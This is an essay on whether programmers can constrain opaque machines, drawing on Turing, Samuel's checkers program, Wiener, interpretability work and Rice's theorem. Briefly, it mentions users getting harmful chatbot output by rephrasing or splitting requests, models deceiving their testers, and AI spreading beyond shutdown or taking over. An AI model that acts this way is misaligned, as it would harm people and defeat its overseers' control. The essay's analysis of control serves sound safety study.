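# Whether programmers can constrain a machine's behaviour when no human understands how it works

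## What it means to understand a machine and what it means to constrain it

A machine is opaque if no human can explain its behaviour from its inner workings, even with full access to them. Large software systems come close, because no one person knows all of the code. Neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image recognition and most of what people now call artificial intelligence, fit the definition better. Companies build and use such machines, but computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether anyone can reliably limit what they do.

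The common view that nobody can control what nobody understands is much more plausible for some meanings of "understand" and "control" than for others. Understanding covers several kinds of knowledge, and a person can have one kind without the others. A constraint on a machine can be anything from a mathematical guarantee to a promise to fix problems later.

### Programs, specifications and networks

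A program is a list of instructions for a computer. The mathematician Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), called it a "table of instructions". He described the machine that carries it out as having a store that holds numbers, a unit that performs single operations on them, and a control that takes the instructions in order. A typical instruction adds the number in one position of the store to the number in another. Others make the machine jump back to an earlier instruction, or jump only if some position holds a zero. Jumps let a very short list produce a very long computation, so a person who has read every line may still have little idea what the program will print.

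A specification states exactly what a program must or must not do, but leaves open how. "Print these names in alphabetical order" becomes a specification once somebody settles how to treat accents and capitals, and many different programs could meet it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats defining a system's purpose and checking whether the system works as specified as separate research tasks. In formal verification, the strictest kind of checking, somebody proves mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that a program meets its specification on every input the proof covers. Every such proof takes some hardware, software and assumptions for granted, and these make up its trusted base.

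The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, describes a neural network as layers of simple connected units, loosely inspired by nerve cells, and calls the strength of each connection a weight. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by the weight on its connection, adds up the results and, after one more simple operation, passes on a new number. This arithmetic is easy to understand, but whether the program tells cats from dogs or writes sonnets depends on the values of the weights, which are set by training rather than typed in by a person. During training, an automatic procedure runs the network on an example, scores the output, adjusts the weights slightly so that the score would have been a little better, and starts again. For the largest models, it does this over billions or trillions of examples. Generalisation is how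 the trained network behaves in situations unlike those it was trained on, and a good training score is no direct evidence of how it will behave in them.

### Two sources of opacity

Some machines are opaque because of their size. Héder (2020), in *The epistemic opacity of autonomous systems and the ethical consequences*, describes a self-driving car as a stack of layers, with driving software running on an operating system, which runs on hardware. Different people build the layers, and each group relies on a lower layer that it did not make. Every detail of the software is knowable, but the knowledge is spread among these groups and no single person understands the whole. If the fault is in the code that handles files, someone can try to find the people who wrote it.

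People can understand the code that defines a neural network without understanding the trained network. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Practitioners understand those lines and teach them to students. After training, the network has millions of weights, and a researcher can print out every one and measure the activity of any unit at any moment. Yet Lillicrap and Kording write that neither they nor anyone they know can say how the network classifies an image as a cat or a dog. Researchers have complete access to the network but lack a description of it that is short enough for a person to reason with.

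Lillicrap and Kording compare trained networks to games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go, although people have long tried to summarise the game in instruction books. Lillicrap and Kording expect networks with broad abilities to be hard to summarise for a similar reason, because they have learned many particular facts about the world that do not follow from one another. Their example is that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns tend to hold them. They present this as a conjecture and allow that somebody may yet find an intermediate language for describing how a trained network works.

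Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour by what happens inside it, often by looking for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something a human can name. The field has made progress since 2019, but its researchers are still modest about the results. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which presents a tool from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, describes the numbers inside Claude as difficult to understand.

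The 100 lines also explain less than they seem to. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the opacity of a trained network's predictions from the opacity of the learning that produced the network. Someone may know the exact rule by which training changes each weight and still have no idea why a particular weight ended up with the value it did.

Whether a large system was written or trained can affect how engineers constrain it. Programmers divide a large system they write into parts, such as one that handles files and another that handles payments, and an engineer can attach a limit to one of those parts. Training doesn't divide a system according to anyone's instructions, and whether it produces divisions that an engineer could use is an empirical question.

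### What counts as understanding

Philosophers who write about opacity usually start from Paul Humphreys's definition. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether and why to trust the result. The process is essentially epistemically opaque to that person if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of these elements. Because opacity is relative to a person and a time, the same process can be opaque to one person and clear to another, or opaque this year and clear the next.

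Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, whose computations are too fast and too complex for any human or group of humans to reproduce. He distinguished this from the ordinary division of labour in science, in which no one person understands the whole but the group does. On this reading, large software is often opaque only to each individual engineer. A simulation is opaque because it has too many steps for people to follow, which can be true even of a program that one person wrote in an afternoon. Humphreys later extended the idea to neural networks. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), he called the new problem "representational opacity", meaning that the patterns inside a network may match no familiar concept, so a person could follow every step and still have no words for what the steps are about.

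Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three causes of opacity: companies and states keep their programs secret, most people cannot read code (which Burrell calls "technical illiteracy"), and machine-learning programs work on a scale and in a manner that even expert readers cannot follow. The essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* objects that Burrell never defines opacity, and treats the third kind as a variant of the opacity Humphreys described. Since disclosure can remove the first kind and education the second, only the third makes a machine opaque in the strict sense.

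It is unsettled how deep that third kind goes. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in principle as well as in practice, meaning that no human, developer or user, may be able to understand core aspects of them, because such systems form their own models of the patterns in their data. That explains why nobody understands them when training ends, but it does not show that nobody ever could. Lillicrap and Kording's more cautious position, which leaves open both success and a proof that success is impossible, seems better supported.

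All these definitions describe what a person lacks, but for the question of constraint it is more useful to ask what a person has. There are at least four possibilities.

Someone who knows a machine's mechanism can explain, step by step, why an input leads to its output. Someone else may be able to predict the output without knowing the mechanism, as a child learns what a door handle does without ever seeing the latch. Knowing the mechanism does not guarantee being able to predict the output, either. Turing admitted that machines often took him by surprise, mostly because he had calculated in a hurry. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to the mistake of assuming that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. A third person might know only what the builders made the machine for.

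The fourth possibility is knowing one fact that is true of every output. Suppose a program always finishes by doubling a whole number and printing the result. Then everything it prints is even. A person can know this without being able to explain any of the thousands of earlier steps, predict a single output or say what the program is for.

Much of the disagreement over whether opaque machines are really opaque comes from conflating these. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that a purely opaque computer system is a category error. People build software for a purpose, make choices along the way and judge the product fit for use, so an outsider can always understand it through its goals and design. An outsider can also study its inputs and outputs. His example is COMPAS, a program that scores arrested people's risk of re-arrest to inform bail decisions. The news organisation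 ProPublica reviewed its results and found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll calls it "malpractice" when the people in charge of a system cannot account for it.

This is a strong reply to anyone who pleads that a system was too complicated for its owners to answer for. But Kroll concedes that learning technologies are generally difficult to understand at the level of mechanism. Knowing a machine's purpose tells an outsider what its builders hoped it would do, and the machine can still fail to do that in ways they never thought of. An audit, likewise, covers only the cases the auditors looked at. Calling the deployment of an unaccountable machine malpractice means that people ought to be able to constrain what they deploy, but they may still be unable to.

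Kroll writes that engineers in safety-critical fields begin from invariants, properties that must always be true of what they are designing. If a pilot's control must always move a certain surface on a plane, for example, the engineers fit several actuators to that surface so that the others can still move it when one fails. An invariant is a fact of the fourth kind that engineers have deliberately built into the machine.

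### How strong a constraint can be

A constraint is a limit on what a machine does, stated with the conditions under which the limit holds and how certain it is to hold. Without these details, "this machine is constrained" means very little.

The strongest constraints hold on every input. The doubling program is an example, provided the computer does its arithmetic correctly, and every such constraint depends on some condition of this kind. Turing distinguished abstract machines, which by definition cannot malfunction, from physical machines, which can. Héder makes the same point about formal proofs: they guarantee that a layer stays within its limits as long as the layer beneath it works, and engineers have only statistics about the bottom layer, such as how many years an average memory module lasts before some of its bits go wrong.

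Other constraints are guaranteed only within a stated operating range, such as between two temperatures or for inputs up to a certain length. They therefore depend on something keeping the machine inside that range, and for a machine that moves about, this may be the machine itself. Héder observes that a self-driving car's software moves the hardware it runs on, so a decision at the top of the stack can take the car into conditions that the bottom of the stack cannot withstand.

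A constraint can also set a maximum probability of failure, such as one in a million uses. That probability depends on how the inputs are chosen, so it is little guide to how often the machine will fail when someone deliberately searches for an input that makes it fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that current techniques can lower the failure rates of AI systems, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

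The weakest constraint is the one people apply after the fact. The machine may do something unwanted, but somebody will notice, stop it and repair it. AI developers do update their systems after release, and for many purposes this is good enough. It requires that the damage be reparable and that the developer still has access to the machine. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, fail the second condition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall these models after release.

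The limits that people most want to place on machines are usually safety properties, which require that some stated bad event never happens. Owicki and Lamport (1982), writing about programs with several parts running at once, explained "never happens" as the program never entering an unacceptable state. They contrasted safety with liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens. Tripakis (2019), in *Formal Specification*, gives never dividing by zero and never letting a voltage exceed a fixed limit as examples of safety, and every request eventually receiving a response as an example of liveness. A program that breaks a safety property does so at a definite moment, so a finite record of the run is enough to show the violation, whereas no finite record can show that a response will never come.

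A machine that does nothing satisfies both of those safety properties, so a proof that an opaque machine never does harm is useful only if the machine still does something. The proof also needs an exact definition of the bad event. "Voltage above the limit" is exact enough to be a specification, but "harmful advice" is not until somebody defines it exactly.

### Understanding without constraint, and constraint without understanding

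Turing's example of a simple machine is a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless somebody holds it with a lever. A lamp lights in one of the three positions. Two small tables, one for the movement and one for the lamp, describe the machine completely. Suppose a programmer requires that the lamp never stay lit for two clicks in a row while the lever is off. The programmer can check this by using the first table to find the position that follows the lit one, and the second to confirm that the lamp is dark there. The programmer understands the machine and uses that understanding to establish that it meets the constraint. Cases like this one probably have a strong influence on people's intuitions about machines in general.

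Understanding a machine does not by itself constrain it. Suppose a counter starts at zero, adds one every second, and must never show more than 999. A ten-year-old could explain the mechanism completely and name the second at which the counter will break the requirement, but the counter would still break it. Although understanding the counter makes it easy to repair, the constraint comes from the instruction someone adds to send it back to zero after 999.

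Less artificial machines go out of bounds for a different reason. Héder discusses one made of DNA that plays tic-tac-toe. Particular molecules stand for the nine squares, a person adds the molecules for a move, and the mixture produces a good reply. Its strategy is perfect and fully known. If the chemicals deteriorate, however, the mixture will still produce some reply, and nobody can tell from the strategy that the reply is faulty. The machine was arguably never fully known, since the account of it left out the condition of the chemicals. But an account of any physical machine leaves something out, which is why the trusted base needs to be stated. People can also overestimate how well they understand a program, even when they have read every line. Owicki and Lamport reported "a rather large body of sad experience" with programs that survived very careful scrutiny and still contained errors.

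For the reverse case, a limit that holds although the observer does not understand the machine, the neatest example is again Turing's. Turing had written a small program for the computer at Manchester, using 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to a number not yet tried. (He was answering the argument that people cannot be machines because nobody has found complete laws of their behaviour. Failing to find the laws by observation, he thought, does not show that there are none.)

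The arithmetic supports Turing. There are 10^16 sixteen-figure numbers, counting those that begin with zeros, and at two seconds each a complete table of replies would take more than 600 million years. He mentioned a thousand years as a reasonable time for such an investigation, which would be enough to test about one number in 630,000. If the program scrambles its input thoroughly, the replies to those numbers don't help predict the rest.

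The observer still knows that the next reply will be a number with sixteen figures and will arrive within two seconds. Past replies cannot make this certain, because a million well-formed replies are consistent with a malformed one next time. Knowing how the program prints would make the form certain. Turing did not publish the program, but suppose its last few instructions take whatever is in a certain part of the store and print exactly sixteen digits from it. Somebody who has read those instructions, and has checked that nothing else in the program can print anything or overwrite them, can be sure of the form of every reply while knowing nothing about the calculation. The time limit is harder to guarantee, because a jump might make the program loop forever. Somebody must either study the jumps or add a timer that cuts the run short.

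Turing knew how the program worked, so it was not opaque in the strict sense. It was opaque only to the observer, as Humphreys's definition allows. The limit on the form of the replies was the same for Turing and the observer.

A modern chess engine comes closer to the strict sense. Many engines use a trained network to rate positions, and nobody can say in full why it rates one above another. Ordinary code around the network lists the legal moves, of which there are 20 at the start of a game, and the engine may play only a move from that list. The ratings affect which move it picks, so an engine with random weights would play very badly but still legally. Programmers have to get the list right, and they check it by counting the sequences of moves it permits from the opening position (20 after one move, 400 after two, 8,902 after three) and comparing the counts with known totals. The constraint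 therefore still depends on human understanding, but only of a small and conventional piece of code. It is also narrow, because losing one's queen is legal. And it is possible only because, fortunately, the rules of chess already define "legal" exactly and the engine can affect the game only by making moves.

The law professor Frank Pasquale made a similar argument about credit scoring in 2016. Even if an algorithm is beyond human understanding, he wrote, people can inspect the data that go into it, restrict the contexts in which anyone uses it and set requirements for its results. For example, he did not want health data in a credit score, and a lender can keep them out without understanding the score. But Pasquale also conceded that proxies in the remaining data can undermine such rules. A record of purchases may reveal an illness, so a program that never reads a health record can still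 make sick people pay more for being sick, which the rule was meant to prevent.

Chatbots are an example of the remaining combination, in which both understanding and the desired constraint are missing. Their makers cannot explain the answers from the weights, and cannot rely on a chatbot to meet the requirement people care about, which is that it never produce harmful output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that attacks have become more difficult, but that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Chatbots do keep to more mundane limits. A chatbot can produce only text made up of fragments from a fixed list, and whoever runs it can cap the length of an answer.

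## The argument that an opaque machine cannot be reliably constrained

The claim that people cannot control a machine they do not understand is older than the neural networks that now prompt it. Writers raised its main points, and several replies, between 1843 and 1960, in a dispute over whether a machine can do anything its programmer did not tell it to do.

### Lovelace, Turing and what an order settles

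Ada Lovelace's notes of 1843 describe the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In Note G, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints in full, she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that it was not meant to originate anything, but that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". In the longer passage that Libarynth's *the analytical engine* quotes, she said its purpose was to make available what people already know, though she expected it to shed new light on many subjects in the process.

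Turing pointed out in a footnote that Lovelace's sentence does not contain the word "only", yet people have often repeated it as the rule that a machine can do only what its programmer tells it to do. That rule is comforting because whoever gives all the orders would seem to be in charge. But Lovelace recognised that someone could give an order without foreseeing its results. In Note D, she wrote that several sets of effects often go on in the engine at once, each influencing the others, and that it is difficult even to trace them correctly.

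Turing's reply that machines often surprised him is weaker than it looks, because by his own account more careful calculation would have prevented most of the surprises. His remarks about learning are more important. Turing thought that writing a program to imitate an adult mind would take too long, so programmers should write a simpler one that imitates a child's mind and then teach it. One way to do this is to build the machine so that it becomes less likely to repeat whatever it did shortly before a punishment, and more likely to repeat whatever it did shortly before a reward. Turing noted that a teacher who uses only rewards and punishments can convey no more information than the number of them given. That is enough to establish whether the behaviour is acceptable, but not how the machine produces it.

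Turing remarked that the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but he added that the teacher may still be able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. He also addressed the apparent paradox that learning can change a machine's rules even though those rules describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules, which hold for a while, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. So a learning machine still has some rules that learning does not change, and a programmer can write those rules and know what they are.

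### How a checkers program learned to beat its author

Arthur Samuel of IBM gave the debate a working example in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). He described a program that could learn, in eight or ten hours of machine time, to play better than the person who wrote it.

Before any learning, the program chose its moves by looking ahead. It listed its own legal moves, the opponent's legal replies and so on, usually for at least three moves and never for more than twenty, and scored the positions where it stopped. Then it worked backwards, assuming the opponent would always pick the lowest score and the machine the highest. Suppose move A allows replies worth 20 and −7, while move B allows replies worth 4 and 3. Move A is worth only −7, because the opponent would choose that reply, and move B is worth 3, so the program plays B. It could not look ahead to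 the end of the game, because Samuel estimated that a complete search would involve about 10^40 choices of move and take 10^21 centuries even at three billion choices per second.

The score was a weighted sum of measures of the position, such as how freely a side could move. One version of the program learned by rote, storing about 53,000 positions with the scores it had calculated by looking ahead. When a stored position turned up three moves into a later search, its score already reflected a three-move search, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. This version learned to play the opening well but remained poor in the middle of the game.

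A more ambitious version changed its own weights. Samuel supplied 38 terms, of which the program used 16 at a time and held the rest in reserve. He did not specify how much each term mattered or even whether it counted for or against a position. As it played, the program compared the score it had first given a position with the score it got by looking ahead from its next turn. If the later score was higher, the terms that had counted in the position's favour probably deserved more weight. The program tracked the correlation between the sign of each term's contribution and the sign of the difference between the two scores. It used these correlations to set the weights, and reversed a term's sign if its correlation was negative. Every so often it moved the least useful term to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with the one at the top.

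Two copies of the program, Alpha and Beta, played each other. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. When Alpha had lost three games, the program set Alpha's top weight to zero to get it out of whatever dead end it had reached. In the first 28 games, at least 20 different terms held the top weight at some time, and two of them later returned to the top with their signs reversed. The program played extremely poorly in the first seven games. By the end, people were describing it as a better-than-average player, although it still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner.

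Samuel fixed one weight so that learning could not change it. It belonged to the term for piece advantage, which rewarded having more pieces than the opponent and so in effect defined the program's task. With the sign reversed, he wrote, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving pieces away. Fixing the term also prevented a second failure, which he mentions in a footnote. The program learned by making its earlier scores agree with its later ones, and it could have done that perfectly by scoring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board.

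### What Wiener and Samuel each got right

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) noted that after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, checkers programs could beat the people who had programmed them. He concluded that the programs had escaped from their makers' "completely effective control". He used this example against the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody put it in. He thought people who held that view often inferred that a machine must always remain open to human interference.

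Wiener's main argument was that people may understand a machine too late to control it. He allowed that they may eventually be able to understand any machine they make, but this could take generations, and the machine may have finished its task long before then. Criticism is useless after the damage is done, so people have to understand what the machine is doing while it is doing it. An off switch does not solve the problem, because somebody has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, who may have healthy muscles but cannot stand because the muscles and tendons send back no information about the body's position. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner may be bankrupt, with a warehouse full of unwanted bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

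Wiener had a separate worry, that a machine might be given the wrong purpose. A machine that learned to fight a "push-button war" would have to practise on war games, because there would be too few real wars to learn from. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points in a way the country would not survive. The mismatch would come from the rules people had written, though understanding the machine better might help them notice it in time.

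Samuel answered in the same journal that September. In the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and, apart from the occasional malfunction, produces nothing that people haven't put into it. He said any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

Samuel was right about where the program's goal came from. He had fixed the piece-advantage term, and learning could not alter it. Nor could learning produce an illegal move. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, whose preface is dated August 1963, Wiener acknowledged that such machines choose only among moves that the rules allow. Samuel could also list the leading weights whenever he liked and restore an earlier state by hand if the learning went wrong. Once the program could beat him at checkers, he no longer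 controlled who won, but he still controlled what the program was able to do.

But Samuel's reply proves less than he wanted. Lovelace and Turing had both seen that something can follow from a programmer's rules without the programmer foreseeing it or wanting it. Samuel himself wrote the rule that earlier scores should agree with later ones, and a program that scored every position by counting the squares on the board would have followed it. He blocked that outcome because he happened to think of it. But he also reports that a programming error, which someone had likewise introduced without foreseeing its effect, stopped Beta from taking over Alpha's weights during part of one series of games. Wiener was right that people can write rules without knowing what they will do, and that it matters how long people take to find out.

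Samuel's checkers program was still poor evidence for a claim about opaque machines. Its sixteen weights fit easily on a sheet of paper, and a person had defined every term they multiplied. Samuel had chosen not to try inducing learned behaviour in a randomly connected network, because he thought practical devices of that kind were a long way off. Today's neural networks are much closer to the approach he set aside than to the program he built, and Turing's remark about the ignorant teacher fits their makers far better than it fits Samuel.

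Samuel never changed his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject neither a myth nor a threat to man. In comments he drafted almost two decades later, Samuel (1981) wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and objected to attacking the computer for human failings. That objection may settle who is to blame for what a machine does, but a programmer can be entirely to blame and still have been unable to prevent it.

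### Later versions of the claim

In his reply, Samuel assumes that the machine carries out a programmer's intentions. In 1967 the AI researcher Marvin Minsky objected that a large program written by several people may have no single programmer. An essay in Eurozine on the history of black boxes quotes him as answering "There isn't any one programmer" to the saying that a program only does what its programmer told it to do.

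Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, devoted a chapter of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) to "incomprehensible programs". As the essay in Eurozine recounts, he wrote that teams assemble large systems over many years, and that most of the original programmers have moved on by the time anybody uses them. He concluded that nobody can know the criteria by which such a system reaches its decisions, and that the system becomes immune to change, because any substantial modification by people who don't understand it in detail will very likely break it, perhaps for good. In 1987 he said that it was too late to control large systems, because they are products of a history that nobody can recover. His example was Globus, a simulation of the world economy with about 10,000 lines of code.

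If Weizenbaum was right about immunity to change, people would lose even the weakest kind of constraint, noticing the damage and repairing the machine. But this is the easiest part of his case to doubt, because developers constantly change the web browser Firefox, which, according to the essay in Eurozine, has about ten million lines of code, a thousand times as many as Globus.

More recent writers apply the argument to trained networks. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, credits his colleague Chris Olah with the saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions, but they cannot predict the exact structure that results and find it hard to explain afterwards. Amodei argues that because developers do not understand the mechanisms, they cannot reliably predict harmful actions they never intended,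 and so struggle to rule them out. There are also many ways to trick a model into revealing dangerous information, and developers can discover them only in practice. He says companies keep AI systems out of many high-stakes uses partly because "we can't fully set the limits on their behavior". He does not think the difficulty is permanent, and expects research on the insides of networks to reduce it.

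In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that engineers understand the process that grows an AI but not the mind it produces, and that training an AI to behave well does not determine what it will pursue once it has new options. They expect a superintelligence, meaning a machine far better than people at almost every mental task, to kill everyone if anybody builds one with anything like present methods and understanding.

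In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concludes that the control problem has no solution. He thinks people can at best make AI safer, never 100% safe. He grants that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable, but he focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and holds that partial safety is worthless when human survival is at stake.

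This argument is only partly about opacity, since a machine that kept rewriting itself would be hard to constrain even if people fully understood its first version. The focus on the worst case also limits what the conclusion can cover. Yampolskiy reasons that a solution to the hardest version of the problem would also solve the easier ones, which is plausible, but the easier ones may be solvable even if the hardest is not. He also points out that nobody has proved the problem solvable, which is a fair criticism of the field's optimism but not evidence that the problem has no solution.

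### The argument in four premises

None of these writers sets out every step, and they disagree about a good deal. The argument that most of them come close to sharing runs roughly as follows:

1. To exclude a behaviour in every situation, somebody must know what in the machine would produce it.
2. Nobody knows this about an opaque machine.
3. Tests cover only finitely many situations.
4. No other method gives assurance about the situations that nobody has tested.

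Therefore nobody can reliably constrain an opaque machine.

Premises 1 and 2 are meant to rule out absolute guarantees. Premises 3 and 4 are needed for the case against weaker assurances, such as a low failure rate.

Premise 1 is false if even one machine certainly never does some particular thing although nobody can explain how it chooses what to do. The chess engine that rates positions with a network but takes its moves from a list of legal ones seems to be such a machine. A defender of the premise can fairly answer that somebody does know what would produce an illegal move, namely a mistake in the code for the list. But if "knowing what would produce it" means knowing one such fact about one part of the machine, premise 2 is false, because people know such facts about some opaque machines. If the phrase means knowing the whole mechanism, premise 2 is true by definition but premise 1 is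 false. The argument therefore works only for behaviours about which people lack even the first, more limited kind of knowledge. Harmful advice is probably one of them, since nobody can list the harmless sentences as a programmer lists the legal moves.

To refute premise 2 for a particular machine and behaviour, someone would have to identify everything in the machine that could produce the behaviour. Finding one cause would not be enough, because training may have created others. They would not have to explain the rest of the machine. Opacity depends on what people understand at the time, so the premise can be true of a network today and false of the same network in ten years.

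Premise 3 is false of small machines. A program that takes two whole numbers from 0 to 255, stores nothing between runs and involves no randomness has 65,536 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. Checkers already has far too many positions for this. The premise is true of big machines, but tests can still put a statistical limit on how often they fail. A machine that fails with probability p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. If a machine passes three million such tests, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in a million uses.

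That inference holds only if the tests resemble the real uses. Amodei adds that outward behaviour is an especially poor guide to deceit. He compares testing for it to asking people whether they are terrorists.

Premise 4 is the easiest to attack because it covers every possible method, so a single method that works would refute it. A proof about the finished machine might work, or a barrier around it. The essay in Eurozine describes another candidate, used in aircraft, in which separate teams write different software for the same controls and two systems that agree can overrule a third. Defenders of the premise sometimes appeal to undecidability, the mathematical result that no single procedure can answer certain questions about every program. Others argue from experience. The same essay quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who observes that large teams working for years cannot prove a 1,000-line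 program safe from hackers, and infers that nobody will prove very much about large AI systems. But safety from every hacker is an unusually ambitious thing to prove, so the failure to prove it is little evidence against narrower guarantees.

What counts as evidence also depends on whether the conclusion means that nobody can constrain these machines yet or that nobody ever could. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "impossible" can mean either that somebody has proved, from stated assumptions, that something cannot be done, or "I can't see any way to do that." Yudkowsky added that he had only ever meant the second, whereas Yampolskiy wants a proof. Amodei claims only that developers cannot constrain these machines yet, and Yudkowsky and Soares likewise tie their warning to present methods. Wiener claimed that people might eventually understand any given machine, but too late for the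 understanding to help.

A long record of failures is good evidence that programmers cannot yet reliably constrain an opaque machine, but it is rather weak evidence that the task is impossible. Their present inability is reason enough for many decisions, such as keeping a machine out of a power station this year. Researchers would have reason to stop looking for a method only if the task were impossible.

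### People, animals and institutions

People already constrain one another fairly well without understanding how one another's minds work. According to the essay in Eurozine, the Polish writer Stanisław Lem noted in *Summa Technologiae* (1964) that every human being is a device which others use without knowing its algorithm. Shops, for example, hire cashiers without examining their brains. A 2025 blog essay, *Why Human Alignment Works Without Interpretability*, bases its whole case on this observation. Children pick up norms by imitation and correction, without first learning abstract principles, and communities maintain those norms through praise, disapproval, punishment and exclusion. On this account, constraint works because people respond to correction, and nobody has to see their motives.

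The comparison with cashiers weakens premise 1 less than it may seem to, because the premise concerns excluding a behaviour in every situation, and no society has stopped all cashiers from stealing. The comparison does refute a looser idea that often accompanies the premise, that nobody can sensibly rely on what they do not understand. Shops rely on cashiers because theft is rare, the losses are bearable and the till keeps a record. Similarly, nobody understands everything that goes on inside a large bank, but a rule that two people must sign for any large payment makes fraud harder, whatever the two of them are thinking.

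Animals come closer to a real counterexample. A zoo that knows how high tigers can jump can build a higher wall, without knowing what would make a tiger try to jump it. This works partly because tigers do not become better jumpers from one year to the next. The makers of a machine that is still learning, or that they plan to replace with a stronger one, cannot count on such a fixed limit.

Defenders of the argument reply that the human and animal cases depend on conditions that machines may not meet. One is a shared nature. People are fairly good at guessing how others will react because they are alike. Nearly everyone fears pain and disgrace, and a colleague who has been honest for ten years is probably honest for ordinary reasons. A machine might behave just as well for ten years for different reasons, which could later cease to apply. Wiener expected bad results wherever "two agencies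 essentially foreign to each other" try to achieve a common purpose that they have not fully communicated. It is hard to say how foreign a chatbot is. It learns from human writing and often answers as a person would, but training rewards that resemblance, so the resemblance is weak evidence that its internal workings are similar to a person's.

Whether a machine can be constrained also depends on how much power it has. *Why Human Alignment Works Without Interpretability* argues that disapproval and exclusion work on people because no single person can overpower society and everyone depends on the cooperation of others. It concedes that the method fails when these conditions don't hold, as when authoritarian regimes suppress the dissent that would have corrected them. The method also fails with sociopaths, who appear to respond to norms while exploiting them. Wiener made a related point about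 slavery. Owners wanted slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but he thought that nobody could have both completely, and that many clever Greek slaves must have dominated less intelligent Roman masters. Power doesn't depend only on intelligence, however. A very capable program that runs on one company's computers, where the staff can switch it off, is in a weaker position than a less capable one that has spread to thousands of machines.

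The remaining condition is time to correct mistakes, which was Wiener's main concern. Human norms developed over millennia, and *Why Human Alignment Works Without Interpretability* acknowledges that AI developers do not have that long. Scale shortens the time further. A dishonest cashier can empty one till before the manager notices, but a program with a million users can make the same mistake for all of them in one afternoon. A company can regain some of that time, even without understanding the program, by starting with a hundred users instead of a million.

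## What mathematics proves about checking an arbitrary program

If developers could check a program before anyone ran it, they would depend less on having time to correct its mistakes. Mathematicians proved in the 1930s that no single procedure can do this for every program. The result applies just as much to programs that people understand, and it is much narrower than the conclusion several writers on AI draw from it, which is that nobody can reliably constrain an advanced machine.

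### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input and always determines correctly, in a finite time, whether the program will finish. Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists, and Alonzo Church independently proved an equivalent result. Mathematicians call a problem undecidable if no procedure gives the right answer in every case.

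Suppose a procedure solved the halting problem. A programmer could then write a program that applies the procedure to its own text and does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The program loops forever if the prediction is that it will finish, and stops if the prediction is that it will run forever. Either prediction is wrong, so the procedure doesn't solve the halting problem.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result from halting to any property of a program's behaviour, meaning what it outputs for each input, that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem is that no procedure can decide for every program whether it has such a property.

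Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it ever prints the word LAUNCH. To find out whether some program P finishes on some input, a programmer could write a new program that runs P on that input, with P's own printing turned off, and then prints LAUNCH. The new program prints LAUNCH if and only if P finishes, so the checker's result would show whether P finishes. No procedure can determine that for every program and input, so the checker cannot exist.

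The same construction works for every property that the theorem covers. If a program that runs forever and outputs nothing lacks the property, we pick a program G that has it and write a program that runs P silently and then behaves exactly like G. The combined program has the property if P finishes and lacks it if P doesn't. If the endless program has the property, we pick a G that lacks it, and the checker then answers "no" if P finishes and "yes" if it doesn't.

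Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, so a procedure can check whether a program has fewer than 100 lines. The theorem also doesn't rule out checking whether a program finishes within a million steps on a given input, since running the program for that many steps gives the answer.

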